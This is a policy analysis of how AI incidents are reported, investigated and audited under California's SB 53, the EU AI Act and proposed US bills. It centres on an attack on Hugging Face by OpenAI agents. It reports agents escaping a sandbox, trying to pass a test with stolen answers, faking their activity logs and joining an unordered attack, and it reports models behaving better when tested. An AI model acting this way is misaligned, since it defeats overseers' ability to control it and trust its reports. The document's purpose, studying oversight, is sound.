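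Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* quotes the clause, which requires summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. A company that carries out few assessments has little to summarise. It can't easily ignore internal risks, because its published safety framework must explain how it manages them, but the law sets no minimum standard for an assessment.

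*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. Any gap in the definition therefore exists in all three states. The EU's AI Act has a different trigger for reporting, as the table shows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
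|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Serious incident, such as a death, major damage or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
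| Publicity | Individual reports exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report by the office | Confidential, with limited exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

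The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

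### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

OpenAI recognised on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If SB 53 covered the attack, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

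That is a fair reading of the text, but the public had reason to expect more. When Newsom signed the law, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) listed cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems among the things companies would have to report.

Three of the four categories clearly don't apply. No one stole a model's weights, nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but that isn't enough without death or injury. The deception category is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) went through its elements in July.

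The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena thought this might count as deception, but the agents might just have used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. In late August METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that there was deception.

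The deception must also have been used to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The sandbox was a control, but the agents escaped it through a software flaw, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. The faked logs fit this requirement better, although OpenAI saw no change to the logs its monitors read. A lawyer for the state could reply that a failed attempt to subvert monitoring still counts, because the statute doesn't say the attempt has to succeed.

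The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. The test was designed to elicit hacking skills in a closed environment, not deception, let alone an attack on a real company.

The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the most difficult. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack did limited financial damage and hurt nobody. They accept that autonomous hacking skills raise the potential consequences of agents' actions, but add that most other capability improvements do too. As evidence of increased risk, about 700 agents joined an attack that no human had ordered, and SB 53 expressly counts cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among its catastrophic risks. But the risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one software company is weak evidence of such a risk.

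Snow's answer was defensible on 10 August, before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings on 26 August. The evidence of deception is now stronger, but the evidence of catastrophic risk is still doubtful. Newsom's office seems to have shared those doubts. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, directed officials to consider a new definition that would cover the recently reported incidents.

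The EU's rules fit this case more closely because the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the rules applied, OpenAI had to report to the AI Office by 25 July. The AI Act may not cover models used only internally, but one of the two models in the attack had already been released. Even so, no court has decided whether the duty extends to a developer's own testing in the United States.

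### What a harm threshold misses

If a law requires developers to report only injuries, officials learn little that they wouldn't learn from the news, and they miss the events that could have warned them. Suppose a fault in test environments lets models escape 20 times a year across the industry, and each escape has a 1% chance of injuring someone. Under such a law, the authority has an 18% chance of hearing about the fault in any given year and waits five years on average for the first report. If developers must report every escape, it receives about 20 reports in the first year.

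The deception category was meant to cover some warning signs, but to know whether it must report an event, a developer has to decide whether the model deceived anyone and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe. These questions are difficult, and answering them may require the investigation that an incident report should prompt. The law also leaves the initial judgement to the company, which has reasons to keep the incident private.

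According to Mission Local, SB 53's reporting duty also didn't cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Reuters linked those agents to OpenAI in September.

Even a company that reports an incident can reveal very little. Its short and plain statement could be truthful and still leave out everything that Arnold and Llerena say officials would need to know about an event like the Hugging Face attack: how strong the sandbox was, what incentives the task gave the models, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, whether similar incidents had happened before, and when the company planned to resume testing.

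Officials also can't infer much from an absence of reports, and so far they have mostly had to trust companies to report incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. She noted that no frontier developer's models had reached the law's thresholds when it passed, so companies may have had nothing to report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

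Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report events such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of its controls. An event didn't have to involve injury or deception, but it had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have disputed that condition much as they now dispute SB 53's.

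California has since turned to older laws. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim requires the attack to count as a critical safety incident. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major developer has found.

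### Two bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI systems. It would also require companies to report "covered incidents" to the department within 15 days.

The bill's list of incidents is broader than SB 53's, and several of them count before anyone is hurt. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the list includes a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage also counts.

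However, the bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill exempts red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) "or other structured testing", and applies only to systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI could claim the testing exemption, although a regulator could argue that the test ended when the agents reached a real company's servers.

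Some exemption for testing makes sense because a developer that deliberately provokes bad behaviour would otherwise have to report every successful test, and might run fewer of them. SB 53 exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. A simpler rule would exempt only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The developer could then decide whether to report without working out what the model intended.

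The FRONTIER Act is more general. It would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, undergo independent evaluation and report incidents, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). As introduced, the bill would also ban new state requirements, which could stop California from fixing its own definition of an incident. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast found nothing in the bill's text to support Representative Lori Trahan's assurance that stronger state rules would survive.

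A federal law could leave California with fewer reports even without overriding SB 53. The state may designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and developers can then choose to follow that rule instead. The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send any reports to California.

Neither bill had become law by late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass his before the session ends in early January, but it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

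### Proposals for a wider duty

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would extend the law to testing and would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. But the quoted passage includes no duty to report such conduct. It is also limited to third parties, so it would not have covered the compromised internal service that OpenAI found days before the attack.

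Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and ask how officials should sort it. They see SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for better laws. Several contributors have since taken jobs with organisations the law affects, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Michael Chen, who works at the Office of Emergency Services.

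The most detailed plan comes from California's Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts in response to Newsom's order. Its November report recommends wider incident reporting and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would let the state regularly measure work that mostly happens out of public view. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

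Under a 48-hour deadline, California would have known about the Medicare intrusion nearly four weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency, provided the wider definition covered the intrusion. Even Anthropic, which sent its notices three days after finding its break-ins, would have had to report sooner. But two days is very little time to understand an AI incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when reporting quickly would interfere with fixing the problem, a company should send a simple notice first and a full report after resolving the incident.

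None of these changes has become law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two bills on independent assessment that Newsom signed in September, but both concern auditors, not incident reports. The 15-day deadline and the narrow definition were still in place when the state published its recommendations on 18 November. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law.

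### When companies report too much

A wider duty could overwhelm officials with reports, as happened with money laundering. Banks must report transactions they find suspicious, and officials use the reports to decide whom to investigate. A bank that fails to report a transaction that later proves criminal may face a heavy fine, but it loses little by reporting a harmless one.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models the effect of raising the fine for failing to report. The bank knows how suspicious each transaction looks, but officials see only whether it filed a report. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that look less and less suspicious. If it reports everything, officials can no longer tell which transactions worried it, and the reports are no more useful than having none. Takáts found that US evidence fitted this pattern, and proposed lower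 fines and a fee for each report.

The same thing could happen with AI incidents. Suppose a company's monitors flag 10,050 events in a year. Fifty look alarming and each have a 20% chance of being serious, 1,000 look odd and each have a 1% chance, and 9,000 look routine and each have a 0.01% chance. Each report costs the company $5,000 in staff time. The authority eventually learns of every serious event the company left out and fines it for each one. The company therefore reports an event whenever the chance that it is serious, multiplied by the fine, exceeds $5,000. The authority has time to study 500 reports and picks them at random.

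| Fine for each serious event not reported | Lowest chance worth reporting | Reports | Serious events among them | Serious events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| $1 million | 0.5% | 1,050 | 20 | About 10 |
| $100 million | 0.005% | 10,050 | About 21 | About 1 |

The $1 million fine doubles the number of serious events that companies report, but the authority finds no more of them than before because it can't study every report. Under the $100 million fine, companies report almost every serious event, but the authority finds only one.

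The AI Kill Switch Act would impose penalties of up to $2 million a day. If the maximum applied to a report 30 days late, the penalty would total $60 million, enough to make the company in the example report even routine events.

Unlike a bank, which reports its customers, an AI company reports itself, so a report can bring lawsuits and bad publicity as well as paperwork. If the lawsuits and publicity add $100,000 to the expected cost of each report, the company in the example would report only its 50 alarming events under a $1 million fine, and nothing under a $100,000 fine. California probably now has more reason to worry about too few reports than too many. Keeping reports confidential lowers their cost to the company, which is one argument for exempting them from public records law.

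A company could also use a broad reporting duty to hide a serious incident. If it files one serious report among 5,000 trivial ones, it has obeyed the law, but officials may never notice the serious one. A rule could require each developer to rank its incidents and describe the worst ten in detail. To hide a serious incident, the company would then have to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than excessive reporting.

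Arnold and Llerena would require rapid, detailed reports only for a small number of severe events and let companies report the rest periodically, in anonymised and aggregated form. Officials might learn, for example, that a developer's models tried to leave their sandboxes 300 times in a quarter and reached the internet four times. They could compare those figures with earlier quarters and investigate the four cases in which a model reached the internet. The comparison would require every developer to count the same way, so the state would have to define what counts as an attempt.

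Wider reporting also takes up companies' time. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that SB 53 would make developers spend resources on hypothetical risks. The break-ins of 2026 have made this a weaker argument against reporting escapes, but it still applies to long reports on trivial events.

### Who reads the reports?

In California, developers and members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services through the same online portal. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. A victim that spotted an AI intrusion before the developer did would therefore have no guarantee that anyone would read its report.

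The workload could grow quickly. If the office received 20,000 incident reports a year, roughly the size of the backlog reported in September, it would need five or six full-time staff to spend half an hour on each, and more than 400 to spend a working week on each. It would need people who can recognise the few reports that need a week's work, and such people are scarce and expensive to hire.

The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A report about a new hacking ability, for example, may be more useful to a federal cybersecurity agency than to California's government. Arnold and Llerena criticise laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, and give Illinois as an example.

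From January 2027, the office must also produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. Under the current definition, the first summary may contain very little, even though there were repeated break-ins in 2026.

The office can do little with a report beyond reading and forwarding it. If a report describes a model leaving its sandbox, SB 53 currently gives the office no power to demand the logs. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer fails to report or lies, but someone has to discover the violation first. The November recommendations would have the office investigate after every emergency shutdown and update the state's safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

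## What can a regulator learn by demanding documents, testing models or placing staff inside the company?

California's Office of Emergency Services can't demand the logs behind an incident report. The European Commission has had the power to demand such records from makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and it can also test the models itself. Some researchers want governments to go further and assign officials to each frontier developer year-round.

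### Europe's powers, from alert to recall

The European Commission's text of *Article 90* of the AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, and it must give the facts and its reasons. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They can't demand evidence from a company themselves, but they can ask the Commission to do it. They need to know enough to justify the request, so they are unlikely to raise an alert about a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

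*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the records that the Act obliges a company to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the company is complying. Each request must specify the information required and set a deadline. *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for a misleading or incomplete answer as for breaking the Act's main rules. If it were lower, a company with a serious breach to hide might prefer to mislead the Commission.

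If the documents are not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model or appoint experts to do so. The office can also test one of the most capable models to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed rules, lets officials request the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. They can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging of the officials' activity. Otherwise, the company might learn which questions officials ask and correct only those answers.

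*Article 93* lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Withdrawing or recalling a model achieves little if the company never released it. The Commission would probably have to order the company to reduce the risk instead, which it can't do until it has tested the model.

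A document request can miss evidence even if the company answers it honestly. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff treated early signs of its agents' escape as software faults. If officials had asked for all records of agents leaving a sandbox, an honest search might have missed a file about an outage. Officials couldn't review everything, because OpenAI has billions of runs. They could instead pick a few hundred runs at random and ask for the full records, so that the company doesn't choose what they read.

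Some companies may not cooperate. The law firm Sorainen (2026) describes a case under the EU's foreign subsidies law in which the Commission took the preliminary view that the online retailer Temu had failed to comply with several requests for information and documents. The Commission had also carried out an unannounced inspection in Ireland, but Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act give it no power to arrive unannounced at an AI developer's offices.

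### The first binding requests

Before August the AI Office relied on voluntary discussions with companies, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says these remain its "first tool of choice". The Commission sent its first binding requests in the last week of August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. A company that doesn't answer receives a second request, and faces a fine if it ignores that one too.

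About 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 received separate questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The Commission did not name any of them at first. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them.

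DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that all the companies replied, and in November officials were still studying the answers. But most of the August questions concerned procedures, so a developer could have truthfully described an excellent written procedure for reading its logs even if nobody followed it.

On 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026),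 she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If a company hasn't noticed an incident, it has no record of it to give officials, although they could ask for the logs in which it would appear.

The companies could also dispute the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Both articles describe the Commission as already investigating the two companies, but in November Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step after the requests for information. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the companies.

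### Investigations in the United States

American authorities have had to use powers that legislators created for other purposes. State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection laws, which commonly let them demand documents before deciding whether to sue. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's sued it in November. If the lawsuit goes ahead, California can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, but OpenAI can contest each demand and the process may take years.

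The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is conducting an industry-wide inquiry. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it covered OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has two main ways to obtain information. It can order companies to file special reports for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything, or it can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, when it suspects a violation. An AI model can be dangerous even if the company hasn't deceived or mistreated any customer, so the FTC may find it difficult to act on some of what it learns.

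In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack. Congress can investigate any subject it might pass a law on, and a committee can compel testimony with a subpoena. A letter from individual members, such as the one House Democrats sent OpenAI in October, cannot compel a response. How far Congress pursues the matter will depend on the new Democratic committee chairs.

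### What officials learn from testing a model

Testing gives officials evidence that the company has not selected. The best recent example is the test in which the UK's AI Security Institute caught models acting against real people and organisations. The 19 unsanctioned actions it reported in August 2026 came from 10 of the test's 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that test was probably between 4% and 15%. Officials can't calculate such a rate from a company's report of a single incident, because they don't know how many runs passed without one.

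The 8% applies only to the models and conditions in that test. The much lower rate of serious break-ins in Anthropic's July review came from different tests.

Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, officials have only an 11% chance of seeing it in 122 runs, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. A company could therefore hinder a test just by giving officials a slow connection. To prevent this, the EU's rules let the Commission set a minimum speed.

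A company could also submit a version of the model with stronger safeguards than the one its staff use, or retrain the model after the test. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, even if nobody at the company intends this. Testing reveals little about what the company knew. To establish concealment, officials would still need the company's own test results to compare with what it told the public.

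Governments mostly depend on developers to let them test AI models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to develop a voluntary framework for this testing. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make testing compulsory. The table compares the order and the bill, using MeriTalk's account of both.

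| | Executive order of June 2026 | American AI Security Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, for models that the rules cover |
| Who tests | Agencies working under the framework | The National Security Agency (NSA) |
| What officials receive | Access to the model | Access to the model, and information on its training, safety tests and planned release |
| When | Before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners | Before first release, and before deployment after a substantial change |
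| How long | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension |
| Can officials delay release? | The order does not authorise them to require approval | Generally yes, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |

Under a voluntary system, the developer with the worst results has the most reason not to take part, and officials can't tell whether a developer that declines fears the results or is just protecting trade secrets. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can't make up for missing participants because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

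Under his bill, a developer could release a model if the government missed the deadline, so an agency with too few testers would approve models by default. The government also might never review a model that the company keeps for itself, because the review comes before release. The bill went to two House committees and, like the other pending federal bills, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it this session.

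### Officials who follow one company

Document requests and tests both depend on officials knowing what to ask for, and supervision is meant to give them that knowledge. Wills summarises the case for supervision in a piece for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Under his proposal, supervisors would start with regular reports from each developer on its activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask about anything that worried them and observe internal meetings. This would let them learn of new capabilities the company had not made public and see how it used its own models.

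In the early years, supervisors might do little more than pass on one developer's good practice to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. Wills argues that supervision should start gently because many of the worst risks are still speculative, and a government can build expertise now without imposing strict rules that may turn out to be wrong. He also expects companies to be more open if this gets them lighter treatment.

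The longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision is justified only if there is no alternative, its aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and it can achieve that aim. The last condition is the hardest to show for AI, because nobody has yet supervised a frontier developer in this way.

Some advocates of supervision want it to be continuous, modelled on the US nuclear regulator's resident inspectors. An AI developer's supervisors would receive some data daily or weekly, meet managers regularly, ask unscheduled questions and occasionally examine one subject in depth. Each team would stay with one developer long enough to learn how it works. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US banking groups.

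Continuous supervision might reveal problems that occasional visits miss. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board more than six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An official who visited once a quarter could have been absent for that whole period, while one who reviewed security alerts every week would have had about six chances to ask about it. A resident official might also have heard the warnings about poor monitoring that two employees reportedly gave executives.

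Regulators may not need to place staff inside an AI company, because most of the evidence about a model is digital. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, walk around a plant to look at pumps and valves. British regulators tend not to station staff permanently in banks, although one of the US bank regulators does. The best reason to work on an AI developer's premises is security, because officials can then examine a model's weights without keeping a copy that someone might steal.

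A company can still hide things from supervisors who work in its offices. Managers can discuss a problem in person and write nothing down. Supervisors can't read everything, so they rely on summaries prepared by the company, which can leave things out. Employees may also be wary of talking to supervisors, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI.

### Should inspectors choose their own targets?

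An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what a regulator can lose without discretion, which worries lawyers because officials can use it unfairly. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator, which inspects factories for pollution. They doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, so the regulator could not decide where the extra visits went.

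The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more often than the others. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's ordinary inspections, because officials normally chose which plants to visit based on what they knew about each one. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten.

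Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a mathematical model they fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random visits achieved little.

An AI regulator would have only a few companies to visit, but it would have to choose among thousands of test runs, internal models and safety claims. A law that required the same yearly checklist for every developer would spread officials' effort as thinly as the random inspections did. But discretion helps only if officials have some idea where to look. Gujarat's inspectors could tell that some plants were likely to be dirty, whereas AI officials would need incident reports, tips from staff and their own tests to choose targets equally well.

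Officials who choose their own targets can avoid companies they like or keep returning to problems they already understand. A regulator could guard against both by letting staff choose most targets and selecting the rest at random, so that every part of a company has some chance of being checked.

### Objections to close supervision

Officials who spend years with one company may come to adopt its point of view, which economists call capture. Wills acknowledges this danger and thinks it is greatest where companies can pay much more than the government. To guard against it, financial regulators rotate staff between companies, make them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and examine the same practice at several companies at once. Comparing companies would suit AI well, because the break-ins of 2026 involved similar weaknesses at different developers. Rotation would help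 less because there are few developers. A long wait before joining a developer would make it harder to recruit supervisors.

Wills responds to the pay gap by arguing that some experts would accept less money in return for serving the public and having real power over decisions. That is plausible for a small team, but the number of such experts is harder to estimate. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes the AI Office unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff for overseeing general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen has said that the models are becoming harder to evaluate, so the office may need better experts as well as more of them.

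Money is a smaller obstacle. If a government assigned a team of 20 officials to each of five developers, and each official cost $500,000 a year including equipment and support, the total would be $50 million a year. A single delayed product could cost one developer more than that. The developers could pay for the teams through a fee.

Supervision also depends on secrecy, because companies speak more freely when officials promise not to publish what they hear. But the public then can't tell whether the officials are doing their job. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, a problem that supervisors knew about went unresolved for a long time while it was kept private. Lawmakers could require supervisors to publish their findings after a fixed delay, without the technical details that would help an attacker, though companies would probably be less candid as a result.

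Companies object that they can't be sure what a supervisor with wide discretion will demand. Wills concedes that flexible oversight makes it harder to know how to comply, and that supervisors could hold back useful innovation. The EU's procedures limit the problem for the most serious decisions. A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. These safeguards offer less protection against informal pressure, such as when a company changes its plans because an official showed disapproval at a meeting.

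### Letting developers police each other

If governments can't hire enough experts, the industry might supervise itself under government control. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members. Thomas bases the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every US brokerage firm must join. FINRA examines more than 3,000 firms and can fine them or expel them from the industry, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The US Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's major rules and can overturn its decisions.

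Thomas proposes that Congress create a new agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum, which most leading developers already belong to, would serve as that body. Each member would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors, and safety staff on loan from the companies would help write the rules. Minor changes, such as an update to a test, could take effect at once, but the agency could reverse them for a period afterward.

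In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk has to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the developer releases the model without doing so, the body can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the body does nothing, the agency could sue.

This plan deals well with pay and expertise. The body could offer market salaries, and people who had worked at a rival developer would know where a dangerous result might be hidden. Rivals also have a reason to expose a competitor that breaks the rules to get ahead, though they may be lenient about any fault they share. If the board had learnt in June 2026 that sandboxes across the industry were leaking, most of its company members would have been voting on whether to stop their own tests.

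Thomas acknowledges that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen powerful members, and would need independent directors, strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He argues that having so few members also makes oversight easier, because a fraudster such as Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers. Madoff's case doesn't support this very well, because the SEC examined him repeatedly and still missed the fraud.

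Common rules would also remove only part of the incentive to hide a bad result. As Thomas argues, a developer loses less by being careful when its rivals must be careful too. But a developer that fails a test must still delay its model while rivals that passed go ahead, so it would gain by concealing the failure. The agency overseeing the body would need people who could recognise this, and would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts.

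## Can outside auditors find what a company hides?

A government that can't hire enough experts can rely partly on private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also let outside researchers work on their premises, where they see records that no company would publish. But the companies have mostly chosen the auditors, and have often chosen which records the auditors see.

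### What an audit can establish

An audit compares a claim with evidence. A claim like "Our safeguards are adequate" is almost impossible to audit, because no particular result would prove it false. A specific claim like "In October our monitors caught 95 of the 100 escapes we staged" is much easier to audit. The auditor can count the escapes, but should also ask who picked the 100, since the company may have left out the kinds its monitors usually miss. Anyone relying on the result needs to know who paid the auditor, and whether anyone outside the company saw the findings before the company edited them.

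Some audits check a company's statements. METR compared the argument in Anthropic's February risk report with the evidence behind it. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, so METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences that let readers see what the review had changed.

Other audits test the models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Tests like these can reveal behaviour a company has overlooked.

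An auditor can also investigate a particular event. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that developers systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the causes of the worst cases. Ideally, independent researchers would run or at least review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigation can establish who knew what and when, provided the company lets the investigators ask.

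### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors' incentives affect audit results comes from factories. Gujarat, India, already required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the state's environmental regulator.

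The experiment covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient. Other technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

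Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while the plants' true emissions were usually higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true share was 59%. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean report. Even if all the plants that failed were really over the limit, at least 56% of those that passed were over it too (52 of every 93).

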